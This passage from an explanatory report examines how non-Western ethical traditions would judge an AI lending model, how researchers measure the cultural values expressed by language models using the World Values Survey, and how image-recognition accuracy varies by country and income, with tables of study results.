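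Confucian ethics also gives the lender a reason to keep people involved in the decision. In 2019 the philosopher Pak-Hang Wong considered what happens when machines replace dealings between people. Confucians believe that people develop their character through ritual, which includes everyday courtesies, so with fewer dealings they would get less moral practice. A loan officer who merely reads out a score may never learn to judge a difficult case. This is an argument against replacing the officer with a model, though the officer could still use one for advice.

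The danger is that roles may not be fairly allocated. A bank could refuse a wife's application because managing money is her husband's role, and claim that it was treating both of them properly. Confucians can criticise this, since Mencius held that a tyrant no longer counts as a ruler, but reminding a husband of his duties does not do enough for his wife. Governments can also misuse the idea of harmony. China's leaders promoted a "harmonious society" in the 2000s, and internet users soon joked that censors had "harmonised" their posts.

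### Indigenous protocols and the option to refuse

In 2020 a group of mostly Indigenous scholars, artists and engineers published *Indigenous Protocol and Artificial Intelligence*, a position paper from two workshops in Hawaii. Protocols are customs that govern how people treat one another and the land. The contributors came from several peoples and did not claim to share a single view. Their shared guidelines ask designers to begin with a particular place and community, and to treat relationships as reciprocal.

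Reciprocity is the idea that anyone who benefits from something takes on obligations to those who provided it. In many Indigenous traditions, these providers include land, water and animals. Suzanne Kite, a Lakota artist who contributed to the paper, models building a computer on building a sweat lodge, and traces the builder's obligations back to the stones and metals that go into it.

A borrower in B might use a loan to clear a forest, repay it on time and count as a success in every fairness measure. On this view, the loan could still wrong the people downstream and the river itself. Repayment records can also be misleading where a community holds land in common. A model designed for applicants who own their homes may rate a family as a bad risk because the family cannot offer its land as security.

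Part of reciprocity is measurable. A bank could report how much of the money it earns in a community goes back there as loans or investments. A related US law, the Community Reinvestment Act of 1977, requires regulators to examine whether banks meet the credit needs of the areas they serve.

But a community might also decide that it does not want a scoring model. In *How Fair is Software Fairness Testing?*, Barcomb, Licorish and colleagues (2026) propose a right to refuse algorithmic decisions altogether. They are software researchers and say they do not speak for Indigenous communities. They worry that a fairness test may require full transparency about knowledge that a community owns and does not want to disclose. A fairness measure cannot help a community decide whether to refuse a system, because it compares the results of a system that the community may not want at all.

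Refusing a system can harm community members who disagree with the refusal. If a council rejects the bank's model, a young woman who needs money to start a business may have nowhere else to borrow. Barcomb and colleagues point out that people often have to live with systems they never accepted, such as a city's predictive policing tools. Members who disagree with a refusal likewise have to live with a decision they never accepted. How far a community may bind its members is partly a human rights question.

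### The same lender under each view

The table applies each view to the lender. Other followers of these thinkers and traditions would fill in some of the cells differently.

| | What the lender should consider | What counts as a wrong | Remedy | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambedkar | What applicants achieve apart from inherited advantages | Rewarding privilege as if it were ability | An equal start and the means to challenge a refusal | A public body in which the groups at the bottom hold real power |
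| Sen | The lives that people lead under each policy | Leaving people unable to do things they have reason to value | The best of the available options | The public, through open debate |
| Ubuntu | Applicants together with their families and neighbours | Damaging or ignoring a relationship | Reconciliation, such as a new repayment plan | Everyone affected, by consensus |
| Confucian ethics | How well borrower, lender and state fulfil their roles | Neglecting the duties of a role | Making the negligent party do its duty | A person whose role makes them responsible |
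| Indigenous protocols | The community and its land | Taking without giving back | Giving back and restoring the relationship | The community, by its own customs |

A bank could combine several of these views, for example by using equal opportunity to check its decisions, negotiating with anyone who falls behind, and following up with borrowers to see how they are living. But the bank could not work out from any of the five how many refusals in A would be as bad as one default in B.

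Someone would also have to pay for the extra work. On the panel that Digital Watch reports, the internet governance scholar Milton Mueller doubted that developers could adapt AI to every cultural nuance and expected market demand to determine how far they go. His prediction is plausible, but market demand is a poor way to decide what is just, because people with little money create little demand. In *Same Stereotypes, Different Term?* (Radiya-Dixit and Christin, 2025), an Indian researcher says that engineers add features such as cash payment for Uber to sell products in India, but "never invent a plug-in when it's not about selling".

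### Who speaks for a tradition?

Radiya-Dixit and Christin interviewed 20 scholars and practitioners in AI ethics about the term "Global South", which usually refers to the poorer countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and Oceania. The interviewees said the term often suggests that these countries are all alike, that they are behind in developing and regulating AI, that their people do not understand technology, and that they are mainly a market for other countries' products.

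An Ethiopian participant recalled that a moderator had asked him about AI regulation "in Africa", as if its more than 50 countries shared one policy. A South African said that her country and China do not belong to the same Global South, because China is one of the powers that push South Africa around. A Black Brazilian felt that the experiences of Black Brazilians and lower-caste Indians were often closer to each other than to those of São Paulo's white elite.

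Yet 18 of the 20 interviewees had used the term in their own publications, only two of them in an openly critical way. Several said that American and European reviewers and funders expect it. The interviewees all spoke English, most had doctorates, and the researchers had looked for people who already wrote about global politics. The interviews are therefore good evidence of how people in AI ethics use the term, but not of what people in Lagos or Lima think of it.

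Kwak and Stefflbauer's account of ubuntu has this problem. They write that in the Global South the self is inseparable from its relationships, but they support this mainly with African philosophy. Ambedkar does not fit this description, because he defended the uniqueness of each individual against a community that fixed people's work and rank at birth. On the same panel as Chin, Tejaswita Kharel of National Law University Delhi explained fairness in India in terms that European lawyers also use: equality, non-discrimination and inclusivity. Kharel based equality on India's constitution.

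Slogans about a tradition can also hide whom it has harmed. Sambasivan and colleagues list purity among the moral values that Western researchers may overlook. Singh and colleagues describe how ideas of purity keep lower-caste domestic workers out of the kitchen and away from the baby. A developer who added purity to a list of Indian values could end up building untouchability into a model. Singh and colleagues warn that caste is older than colonialism, and that some groups in India now use the language of decolonisation to promote Brahminical ideas. They want researchers to criticise colonialism and caste together.

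In *Moving Beyond the Term "Global South" in AI Ethics and Policy* (2025), Radiya-Dixit and Christin recommend naming the country or community, and using a specific body of ideas, such as anti-caste thought, to connect people in different places. They give the example of AmericasNLP, a research group that works with native communities across the Americas on technology for reviving their languages. They do not expect replacing "Global South" with a new label to help. Some of their interviewees preferred "Majority World", but that term also groups very different countries together and could acquire the same associations.

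## Whose values do language models express?

Researchers usually approach this question with the World Values Survey, which also supplied the data for Muthukrishna's scale of cultural distance. They put the survey's questions to a model and compare its answers with those of people in each country. The closer the match, the higher the model's cultural alignment with that country. High alignment isn't necessarily good, since a model could align closely with a country where most people believe that men make better business executives than women.

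Researchers can measure how a model answers when the prompt names no country, how well it predicts the answers of people in a given country, and how it treats its users. These measures can give very different results. For example, OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in 2024, answered much like Finns when no country was named, but it could also imitate Jordanians well.

### How the survey test works

A researcher gives the model a multiple-choice question and works out how often it picks each option, either by asking many times or by reading the probabilities that the model assigns to the options. The survey supplies the share of people in each country who chose each option. A simple way to compare the two is the total variation distance:

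d = ½ × (|m₁ − c₁| + |m₂ − c₂| + …)

Here m₁ is the model's share for the first option, c₁ is the country's share, and so on. The distance is 0 if the shares are identical and 1 if the model never picks an option that anyone in the country chose. With two options, it equals the difference between the model's share and the country's share for either option.

In *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (2023), Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues asked an Anthropic model whether a good democracy or a strong economy was more important.

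| | Share choosing "a strong economy" | Distance from the model |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 1.35% | |
| United States | 41.2% | 0.40 |
| Turkey | 48.67% | 0.47 |
| Russia | 83.08% | 0.82 |

Of these three countries, the model is closest to the United States. But Americans and Turks are only 0.07 apart on this question, so Americans are much more like Turks than like the model. A ranking of countries by distance doesn't show how far the model is from even the nearest one.

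Many survey questions have ordered options, such as a scale from "agree strongly" to "disagree strongly". For these, researchers often use the Wasserstein distance, which also counts how far along the scale the answers would have to move. If everyone in a country answers "agree strongly" and the model always answers "agree", the total variation distance is 1, but the Wasserstein distance on a four-point scale is one third. To get an overall score for a country, researchers average the distances over all the questions.

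### Older models resembled Western publics

Durmus and colleagues built a dataset, GlobalOpinionQA, from 2,556 questions in the World Values Survey and the Pew Research Center's international surveys. They compared the model's answers with people's answers using a related formula, the Jensen–Shannon distance. The model's answers were most similar to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia, and some European and South American countries.

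Asking the model questions in Russian, Chinese or Turkish did not make its answers most similar to those of people who speak these languages. Naming a country in the question shifted the answers towards those of its people, but sometimes too far. About 31% of both Russians and Americans said that sex between unmarried adults was morally unacceptable. The model chose this answer 0.8% of the time by default and 73.9% of the time when asked how a Russian would respond.

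Atari, Xue and colleagues (2023), in *Which Humans?*, compared the answers of one of OpenAI's GPT models with those of 94,278 people in 65 countries. GPT's answers were most similar to those of people in the United States and Uruguay, and least similar to those of people in countries such as Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan. The similarity fell as a country's cultural distance from the United States on Muthukrishna's scale increased, with a correlation of −0.70 across 49 countries. Some patterns in GPT's answers, however, were unlike those of any human population.

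The same team also gave GPT a word-grouping task. Given "shampoo", "hair" and "beard", people in WEIRD societies tend to pair hair with beard because they belong to the same category, while people elsewhere more often pair hair with shampoo because they are used together. GPT's choices were closest to those of people in the Netherlands, Finland, Sweden and Ireland.

Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023), in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, placed five GPT models on the Inglehart–Welzel map, which summarizes answers to ten of the survey's questions on two axes. One runs from traditional values, such as religion and obedience, to secular ones. The other runs from survival values, such as economic and physical security, to self-expression values, such as tolerance and gender equality. All five models were nearest to English-speaking and Protestant European countries.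 GPT-4o was 0.20 units from Finland and 4.10 from Jordan.

Telling GPT-4o to answer as an average person from a particular country reduced its mean distance from that country from 2.42 to 1.57. The distance fell to 0.36 for Jordan but rose to 2.43 for Finland, so telling the model to answer as a Finn made it much less like Finns.

Newer models have since replaced the ones in these studies.

### What newer models answer by default

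Why Evolution Is True's *More biases of AI models* (2026) reports that The Economist tested 25 leading models on the World Values Survey in 2026. Most were in the self-expression half of the survey's cultural map, but they were far apart. GPT-4o, from the American company OpenAI, was close to R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, while R1 and a later DeepSeek model were at opposite ends of the axis from traditional to secular values. A developer's nationality therefore does not reliably predict where its models fall on the map.

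The wording of the default question matters too. When Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*, asked Google's Gemma-4-31B to answer as a "typical human", its answers placed it among the Catholic countries of Europe. Eren, Brennen and colleagues (2026), in *Occupational Prompting Reveals Cultural Bias in Large Language Models*, asked five downloadable models to answer as people from 234 occupations instead of different nationalities. The answers given as auditors and cybersecurity analysts were more secular than most, and those given as people in religious occupations were more traditional, but nearly all the occupations stayed in a Western-leaning part of the map. A user who asks for advice from "an experienced accountant" may therefore get advice that reflects Western values, even without asking for a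 Western perspective.

### Predicting how people in a country would answer

Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, tested whether the way a researcher mentions a country affects a model's answers. They put 101 questions from the World Values Survey to four models, in seven languages and for 13 countries. They first asked each question in English without naming a country, and measured the gap between the model's answer and people's answers. They then tried four changes: asking in the local language, saying that the user came from the country, telling the model to answer as if it came from there, and asking it to predict how someone from there would answer.

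The table shows how much each change narrowed the gap. A negative number means that the gap grew.

| Model | Local language | User's country | Answer as a national | Predict a national's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

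Asking GPT-5.4 for a prediction cut the gap from 0.343 to 0.270. Part of the remaining gap comes from the method. The researchers collected one answer per question in each condition, and a single answer cannot match a public that disagrees. If 60% of a country says yes and 40% says no, the best single answer still leaves a gap of 0.4. Gemini's gap fell slightly more, but that result covers fewer questions because Gemini gave a usable answer to only 79% of them.

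Changing the language alone helped little, and it made Qwen's answers worse. Switching languages can alter a model's answers without bringing them closer to those of people who speak that language. In Wedgwood's study, the local language changed every model's answers noticeably, but mostly in unhelpful directions. This is compatible with Han and Liu's *Measuring Ideological Variations in Large Language Models*, which asked GPT, DeepSeek, Qwen and Llama 260 questions in English and in simplified and traditional Chinese, and found that answers depended more on the language than on the model.

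The models predicted some subjects much better than others, doing best on religion and worst on democracy and trust in institutions. GPT-5.4 overestimated how much Indians trust their institutions and failed to predict the high trust that Chinese respondents reported. Asking for a prediction helped most for countries such as Jordan, Egypt, India and China, where people's answers differ noticeably from the models' default answers. For Britain, Canada and the United States, it helped GPT-5.4 only slightly and made Qwen's answers worse. The models seem to have learned the broad contrasts between societies but not the smaller differences between similar ones.

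*Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (Daryani, Bogen and Daepp, September 2026) gives a more favourable picture of prediction. The researchers asked GPT-5.5, Qwen3.6-Plus, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.6 Flash to estimate what share of a population would choose each option, so the models' answers could reflect disagreement among the public. The study covered 40 countries and the ten questions behind the Inglehart–Welzel map.

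When asked only about "a population of adults", the models gave estimates that were on average 0.49 to 0.62 units from a country's true position. (The scale differs from the one Tao and colleagues used.) The average country is 0.40 units from the centre of the map, so guessing the centre every time would have been more accurate. Naming the country reduced the average error to between 0.153 for Gemini and 0.238 for Qwen. Errors were smallest for Iran and largest for Thailand, and three other East Asian societies were among the five worst.

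Earlier models may have been worse at telling countries apart. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) found that models portrayed all countries similarly, placing them near the middle of nearly every scale. Daryani and colleagues mostly did not find this clustering. Claude and Qwen understated the differences between countries on some axes, but the other two models kept countries about as far apart as they really are.

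### Countries that change

A model that places a country correctly today may still misrepresent how the country's position changed over time. Daryani and colleagues compared the models' estimates with surveys from about 1999 to 2023. When they named a country but no year, the estimate often fitted an older survey best. The average lag behind the latest survey was 4.5 years for Gemini, 4.7 for Qwen, 6.0 for GPT and 7.0 for Claude. The true lag may be shorter. This measure cannot be negative, because there is no later survey to match, so even random errors would make a model look out of date.

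The models also underestimated change. Ten countries, including Germany, Brazil and Turkey, had moved clearly in one direction. When the researchers asked about specific years, the typical estimate covered only 45% of the real movement for Claude, 56% for Gemini, 58% for GPT and 68% for Qwen.

The models had even more trouble reproducing reversals. Six countries, including India, Indonesia and Japan, had moved one way and then turned back. Across the four models, that made 24 cases. The model turned sharply at the right time in seven of them, and it also covered at least half the real distance in only four of those seven. A company that used a model instead of a new survey could therefore miss the change it wanted to learn about.

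### Matching the majority and losing everyone else

Developers can try to improve alignment by fine-tuning a model, which means training it further on selected examples. In *Aligned but Flattened*, Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026) fine-tuned six small downloadable models from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral families on answers to the World Values Survey. They then gave the models personas based on people in 14 countries, such as a Chinese female teacher, and asked them 31 questions.

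Fine-tuning raised every model's alignment score by between 1.7 and 11.9 points out of 100, but it also made the personas much more alike. On a measure of how much answers differed between countries, real people scored 37.9 and the original models' personas scored between 17.5 and 31.2. After fine-tuning, all of the models scored below 11, and one version of Gemma scored 0.5.

Suppose, for example, that 60% of a group says yes to a question. A model that always answers yes will match 60% of the individuals. A model that answers yes for a random 60% of them reproduces the group's division, but will match only 52% on average (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). Measuring alignment by how many individuals a model matches therefore rewards it for leaving out the minority's answer. On a question about how often people attend religious services, the fine-tuned models mostly gave the most common answer, although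 only 39% of people had chosen it.

Those six models are small, but Abels and colleagues found that answers from a wider range of models, including versions of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3, varied much less than people's, even within one country. Results improved when the team described a survey respondent's values to the model and asked it to answer other questions as that person would. Errors fell most for countries such as Ghana, where the models' predictions had been poor. But this method cannot replace surveys, because it needs survey data from the country first.

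Fine-tuning can also move errors from one group to another. Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026), in *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, fine-tuned the Polish model Bielik on the five groups whose answers it had matched worst. Its average error fell by 16.8%, but its largest errors were now for elderly Chinese people instead of elderly Americans.

### Do the answers survive a change of format?

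A measurement of a model's values means little if trivial changes to the questions alter it. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested this on five models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash. They asked 180 questions from GlobalOpinionQA, then reversed the order of the options or asked for an option's number instead of its text. These changes often moved a model's average answer by more than the typical difference between the 15 countries in their data (a standard deviation of 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1).

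The answer options also affect the results. Mazeika and colleagues had earlier made GPT-4o choose between saving lives in different countries, and concluded that it valued some nationalities above others. Khan and colleagues also found unequal values when they forced a choice, but when they added a "no preference" option, GPT-4o chose it every time.

Khan and colleagues also tried to make the models answer like people from particular countries. Even with prompts that a program had optimized, the models were on average 1.94 times as far from the human publics as those publics were from one another. Part of this gap probably arises because national averages tend to fall near one another in the middle of a scale, while a model's single answer has to fall on one of the options.

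Research on personality and attitude questionnaires raises a similar worry. Many of these questionnaires include pairs of statements with opposite meanings, to catch people who agree with everything. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which Meyer and colleagues tested 56 models this way. People who scored high on one set of statements scored low on the reversed set, but models that scored high on one tended to score high on both. The models' answers therefore reflect a tendency to agree more than any particular value.

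Didenko and colleagues' own study, from September 2026, is the most direct reply to Khan and colleagues. They gave 20 models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and several Russian ones, 224 short scenarios, each offering two reasonable courses of action, one closer to each end of an axis on the Inglehart–Welzel map. They varied the topic and the role the model played. For 11 of the models, they also varied the language (English or Russian) and the temperature, which controls how random the answers are. Scores shifted by more than 20% of the scale, but the models stayed in roughly the same order. If one model gives more secular answers than another in English, it will probably do so in Russian too.

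This supports comparisons between models more than claims about where any model stands in the world. The researchers did not test the scenarios on people, so they can't say which country a model resembles. They also kept the two options in a fixed order, and the second option was the one that counted towards a model's score in 129 of the 141 scenarios they could classify. A model that tended to pick the second option would therefore look consistently secular or liberal. A small pilot found no substantial effect of order, but the team did not keep full records of it, so the simplest of Khan's tests still needs repeating on newer models.

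Daryani and colleagues found evidence against the claim that prompts cannot make models represent a particular country. They repeated each question ten times and found that naming a country brought all four models' answers much closer to that country's. Averaging over several questions may help, because errors on separate questions can cancel out. Wedgwood and colleagues found evidence for both sides. The wording of the request had a large effect, as Khan and colleagues would expect. But asking for a prediction worked best for three of the four models, which would be unlikely if the effect were random.

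The later results therefore do not refute the finding that single answers are unstable, but they weaken the conclusion that models contain no usable information about countries. Khan and colleagues say that their own results do not make such tests fundamentally invalid. They recommend that researchers publish their plans before running a test, so that nobody can pick the format that gives the most striking result.

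### How a model treats its users

People usually ask a chatbot to edit an email, choose between job applicants or advise on a quarrel with a parent, rather than to fill in a survey. People's answers to the World Values Survey are related to their real behaviour, but Tao and colleagues warn against assuming the same of models.

The evidence so far justifies the warning. According to Didenko and colleagues, one study found correlations below 0.3 between the values models expressed and their choices in a donation task. In another, the median correlation between a model's questionnaire answers and how it completed everyday situations was about 0.04, almost no relationship.

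Tests of behaviour can be unstable too. Khan and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite cover letters to sound, for example, individualist or collectivist, and asked models to rate which applicants they preferred. When the models had to give reasons before a rating, their average preference between long-term and short-term attitudes shifted by 0.77 on a scale from −1 to 1. An employer could therefore change which kind of applicant the system favours just by asking it for reasons.

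In Didenko and colleagues' scenarios, some models' answers depended heavily on whether they were advising a person, acting on a person's behalf or judging someone else's conduct. On the axis from obedience to personal freedom, the most sensitive model's answers shifted 6.5 times as much between roles as the least sensitive model's. A developer who tests a model as an adviser should therefore test it again before letting it act on someone's behalf.

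It is also unclear how a model should respond to a user's nationality. When Wedgwood and colleagues told the models only that the user came from a certain country, GPT-5.4's answers barely moved closer to those of people in that country. They take no side on whether this is a failure, which depends on whether users want local answers or would rather a chatbot not guess their opinions from their nationality. Matching public opinion more closely may also conflict with individual rights, a possibility examined in *Should LLMs Be WEIRD?* by Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia.

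### Why the default leans Western

Durmus et al. and Atari et al. both suspect that models express some people's values more than others' because of their training text, which is mostly English and comes disproportionately from people with internet access. GPT resembled a country's people more closely when a larger share of them were online (a correlation of 0.69). But the correlation with national income was stronger (0.85), and rich countries differ from poor ones in many ways besides internet access.

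Kim and Baek (2024), in *Exploring Large Language Models on Cross-Cultural Values in Connection with Training Methodology*, compared models trained on different text. Yi, which its developers trained on large amounts of both Chinese and English, matched non-Western publics better than most other downloadable models did. Llama 3, trained on text in more than 30 languages, matched Asian publics better than the mostly English Llama 2. These results are some evidence that training text affects whose values a model expresses. But Llama 3 also had more than seven times as much training text as Llama 2, and larger models generally did better in the study, so the added languages may not explain all of the improvement.

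Models built for a particular country or language have not solved the problem. Czolgowski and Iyasele tested an American, a Polish and a Chinese model on people from all three countries, and none did best on people from its own country. The Chinese model, Qwen3-4B, had its largest error on Chinese people. Wedgwood and colleagues found that Jais, a model built for Arabic, predicted the answers of Egyptians, Jordanians and Moroccans worse than all four general models. Qwen3-4B and Jais are small, which may explain some of their error. The results still count against the idea that a local developer or more text in the local language is enough to solve the problem.

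Raters are another possible cause, and those who rated answers for Durmus's model were mainly North Americans. Tao and colleagues suggest that human feedback may explain why GPT-3.5's answers were much more secular than GPT-3's, but they call this speculation. GPT-4's answers moved back towards the global average. Czolgowski and Iyasele cite work by David Rozado, who found that chatbots leaned left on political tests, while the same kinds of models were closer to neutral before fine-tuning. That finding points to the later stages of training, but a model that answers political questions roughly at random will also look neutral.

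Other results fit the rater explanation less well. Durmus and colleagues varied the amount of training on human feedback and, to their surprise, found no strong effect on whose opinions the model resembled. Kim and Baek found that chat versions of models, which developers had trained on human preferences, matched people's answers better than the original versions. Neither study varied who the raters were, so neither can show how raters from countries such as Nigeria or Pakistan would have changed the results.

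There is even less evidence about safety training and written principles. Anthropic based its principles for Durmus's model partly on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and used them to encourage the model to consider perspectives from outside the United States, but the model's answers resembled those of Western publics. The large differences between models from one company suggest that choices made late in training matter, but companies publish too little about those choices for outsiders to tell which ones matter. To separate the causes, a developer would have to train copies of one model on the same text and change only the raters or the principles, for example by using raters from many countries for one copy and from a single country for another.

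## Does data from more places make AI systems work better for more people?

The effect of training data is easier to test on facts than on values. A photo of a bar of soap has a correct label, so researchers can count how often a model mislabels such photos from Nepal and from Britain. This research began with ImageNet and Open Images, two public collections of web images that developers often used to train image-recognition systems.

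### Where the pictures came from

In *No Classification without Representation*, Shankar, Halpern and colleagues (2017) traced as many pictures in ImageNet and Open Images as they could to their country of origin, including about 2 million of the 9 million in Open Images. Of the pictures they could place, about 45% in ImageNet and 32% in Open Images came from the United States. In each collection, about 2% came from India and 1% from China.

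To see whether this mattered, the team asked workers in Hyderabad, India, to find pictures on the web of bridegrooms from communities they identified with. A model trained on ImageNet often mislabelled these pictures as chain mail, a kind of armour. In another set of web photos, a model trained on Open Images recognised bridegrooms from the United States and Australia more consistently than those from Ethiopia and Pakistan. Both tests used web searches, which rely partly on image classifiers, so they may have missed the pictures that are hardest to recognise.

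*Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?* (DeVries, Misra and colleagues, 2019) tested six systems, including ones from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, on photos from Dollar Street, a collection made by photographers who visited people's homes rather than through web searches. The photos showed 117 kinds of household item from 264 homes in 54 countries. An answer counted as correct if any of a system's first five guesses matched the item. Average accuracy was about 10% lower for homes with an income below $50 a month than for homes above $3,500. It was about 15 percentage points lower for photos from Somalia or Burkina Faso than for those from the United States. For a picture of soap from a Nepali home, Microsoft's system guessed food, cheese, bread, cake and sandwich.

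DeVries and colleagues suggested two causes. The standard training collections had too few pictures from Africa, India, China and South-East Asia. The people who built them had also searched the web in English, and searching for the same noun in Hindi brings up visibly different pictures.

### The gap in newer models

*DINOv3* reports Dollar Street results for three generations of Meta's image models. The scoring method, from *Fairness Indicators for Systematic Assessments of Visual Feature Extractors* (2022), averages within each household first so that homes with many photos don't count for more.

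| Model | Low income | High income | Africa | Europe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEERv2 (2022) | 59.7% | 86.6% | 65.9% | 85.6% |
| DINOv2 (2023) | 67.4% | 90.5% | 74.0% | 89.7% |
| DINOv3 (2025) | 69.6% | 90.9% | 76.7% | 90.7% |

*DINOv3* (2025) shows that the gap in error rates between low-income and high-income homes narrowed from 26.9 points for SEERv2 to 21.3 for DINOv3, the newest model. But DINOv3's error rate is still more than three times as high in low-income homes (30.4% against 9.1%), a slightly worse ratio than SEERv2's. SEERv2 has the widest gap in points even though *DINOv2* (2023) describes its training images as geographically diverse, so the way developers train a model must matter too. The test covers only 289 households, so a few unusual homes could also shift the results.

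*STAMP* (2026) compared other vision models on Dollar Street and found that better models were more accurate for every income group, but that accuracy rose by more percentage points for richer households. Meta's models may have narrowed the gap partly because they had less room to improve on images from rich homes.

*GeoDiv* (2026) tested four image generators on 16 countries and ten subjects, such as houses and cars. The generators consistently depicted India, Nigeria and Colombia as poor and badly maintained, and newer generators produced less varied pictures. Another AI model rated the wealth shown in the pictures, and its ratings may also reflect stereotypes.

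AI systems do not perform worst on poor countries in every test. *Are Video Generation Models Geographically Fair?* (2026) found that video generators depicted tourist attractions about equally well across regions, though this may be because the generators are not yet very good at depicting attractions anywhere. In *DisasterVQA* (2026), a test on photos of disasters, models did worst on the Middle East when answering multiple-choice questions and on North America when answering in their own words.

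### Commissioned photographs

The most direct remedy is to pay people for pictures of the missing objects. Gapminder, a Swedish foundation, created Dollar Street to show how people live at different incomes. Its organisers chose a list of items, and professional and volunteer photographers recorded them in each home along with the family's income. The version researchers released in 2022 has 38,479 images from 63 countries. According to *Improving Geo-diversity of Generated Images with Contextualized Vendi Score Guidance* (2024), the photographers made a special effort to reach disadvantaged and isolated areas.

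Ramaswamy, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *GeoDE*, asked residents to take the pictures themselves. The project had four steps:

1. The researchers looked for objects that vary in appearance between regions. They ran statistical tests on existing collections, removed unsuitable results such as wild animals, and settled on 40 kinds of object.
2. They chose six world regions and, in each, three or four countries where the data company Appen had enough workers.
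3. More than 4,500 paid workers photographed objects around them, such as three different bags, with no filters and with the object filling at least a quarter of the picture.
4. Appen's staff checked every photo by hand.

Even a word as simple as "stove" caused trouble, and workers sent too few pictures of stoves until the researchers explained that any cooking surface would count. The 61,940 images cost $1.08 each, or about $67,000 in total, not counting the researchers' time.

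Testing on GeoDE revealed errors that an overall score would hide. CLIP, a widely used model from OpenAI, recognised 85.8% of the objects from Europe and 78.7% of those from Africa. It identified 88% of European fences but only 60% of African ones.

To measure what the photos add to training, Ramaswamy and colleagues also replaced most of a set of about 38,000 ImageNet pictures with GeoDE pictures, keeping the total the same. Average accuracy on new GeoDE photos rose from 66.9% to 87.8%. Some of this gain comes from testing on photos that workers took under the same instructions as the GeoDE training photos. On Dollar Street, which had different photographers, accuracy still rose from 60% to 69% across 13 kinds of object, although it fell for dustbins, stoves and medicine. Web data alone may not be an adequate substitute, since *DataComp* (2023) found that its web-trained models did worse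 on Dollar Street than a model fine-tuned on Dollar Street itself.

In both projects, the organisers chose the categories. GeoDE also has no South Asian region, so it leaves out India, Pakistan and Bangladesh, and most of its African photos come from Egypt, Nigeria and South Africa. For MaRVL, a smaller test collection, native speakers of Indonesian, Mandarin, Swahili, Tamil and Turkish, by contrast, chose both the concepts and the pictures.

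### Language data from the people who speak it

Masakhane, a network of African language researchers founded in 2019, invites speakers to start work on their own languages, with or without formal training. By 2020 its members had built and tested translation systems for more than 30 African languages. They translated text, trained the models and judged the results.

For a 2021 dataset called MasakhaNER, native speakers labelled names in local news articles in ten languages, using four standard categories (people, organisations, places and dates). The team checked how often the labellers agreed. A larger version in 2022 covered 20 languages. In tests with this version, data in related languages helped models that had no examples in the target language. Training them on the best-matched other language instead of English raised their scores by an average of 14 points out of 100.

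Aya, a project led by the research lab of the company Cohere, collected instructions and answers for training chatbots. About 3,000 volunteers in 119 countries wrote or corrected some 204,000 examples in 65 languages, and rated and edited one another's work. In 2024 the lab released a model covering 101 languages that outperformed earlier open multilingual models on most tests. But its training data also included far more machine-translated text and examples generated from templates, so the comparison cannot show how much the volunteers' writing helped. In some languages a handful of people wrote most of the examples, so the model may have learned their habits as if they were typical of the language.

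Many Africans would find it easier to speak to a computer than to type. In 2025 African Next Voices released about 9,000 hours of speech in 18 languages from Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa. Researchers in those countries recorded people talking about everyday subjects such as farming, health and education. The project had a $2.2 million grant from the Gates Foundation. If the grant covered the full cost, each hour of speech cost about $240.

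In early 2026, Google and several African institutions released WAXAL, a speech dataset covering more than 20 languages. Many of its speakers described pictures in their own words, which produces more natural speech than reading a script. Only a minority of the recordings have transcripts, which developers need to train systems that turn speech into text.

The number of hours recorded doesn't measure how well a system works. A health service that used these recordings to build a phone line would still have to test it on its own callers, with their accents, bad connections and switching between languages.

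### Lists of stereotypes

A developer who wants to test whether a model repeats stereotypes needs to know which stereotypes to look for. To build SeeGULL, a list of stereotypes published in 2023, Google researchers gave language models known examples and had them generate many more pairs of a group and an attribute. People from each region then judged whether each pair was a stereotype in their society, and others rated how offensive it was. The list contains about 7,750 stereotypes about people from 178 countries and from individual states in India and the United States.

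The team also asked people in North America to judge stereotypes about groups elsewhere, and their answers differed from those of people in the region. A company that asked only Americans would therefore miss some local stereotypes. But the regional raters judged only stereotypes that the language models had suggested, so they might never have seen ones that rarely appear in English text.

SPICE, another 2023 project, instead surveyed people in India and let them describe stereotypes in their own words, including ones about caste, region and religion. This added more than 1,000 stereotypes to those already recorded for India. Asking more people open questions helped where a small panel had failed. In the earlier study by Bhatt and colleagues, which involved some of the same researchers, six annotators could not produce a usable list of caste stereotypes.

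Both lists improve model testing, but developers who find 1,000 more stereotypes still have to change the model and check that the change works.

### What an English filter removes

Commissioned datasets are tiny compared with the web. Models such as CLIP learn from billions of web pictures by matching each one to its caption, and developers have commonly discarded pictures whose captions are not in English. Pouget, Beyer and colleagues (2024), in *No Filter*, tested the effect of this filtering by training some copies of a model on English captions only and others on captions from the whole web, with the non-English ones machine-translated into English. All copies were trained on the same number of examples.

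| Test | English captions only | Worldwide captions, translated |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (objects) | 70.4% | 68.2% |
| COCO (finding the caption for a picture) | 59.3% | 54.0% |
| Landmarks in 84 countries | 43.8% | 49.5% |
| Dollar Street (household items) | 48.5% | 50.0% |
| GeoDE (everyday objects) | 91.8% | 92.8% |
| MaRVL (concepts chosen by native speakers) | 68.3% | 70.0% |

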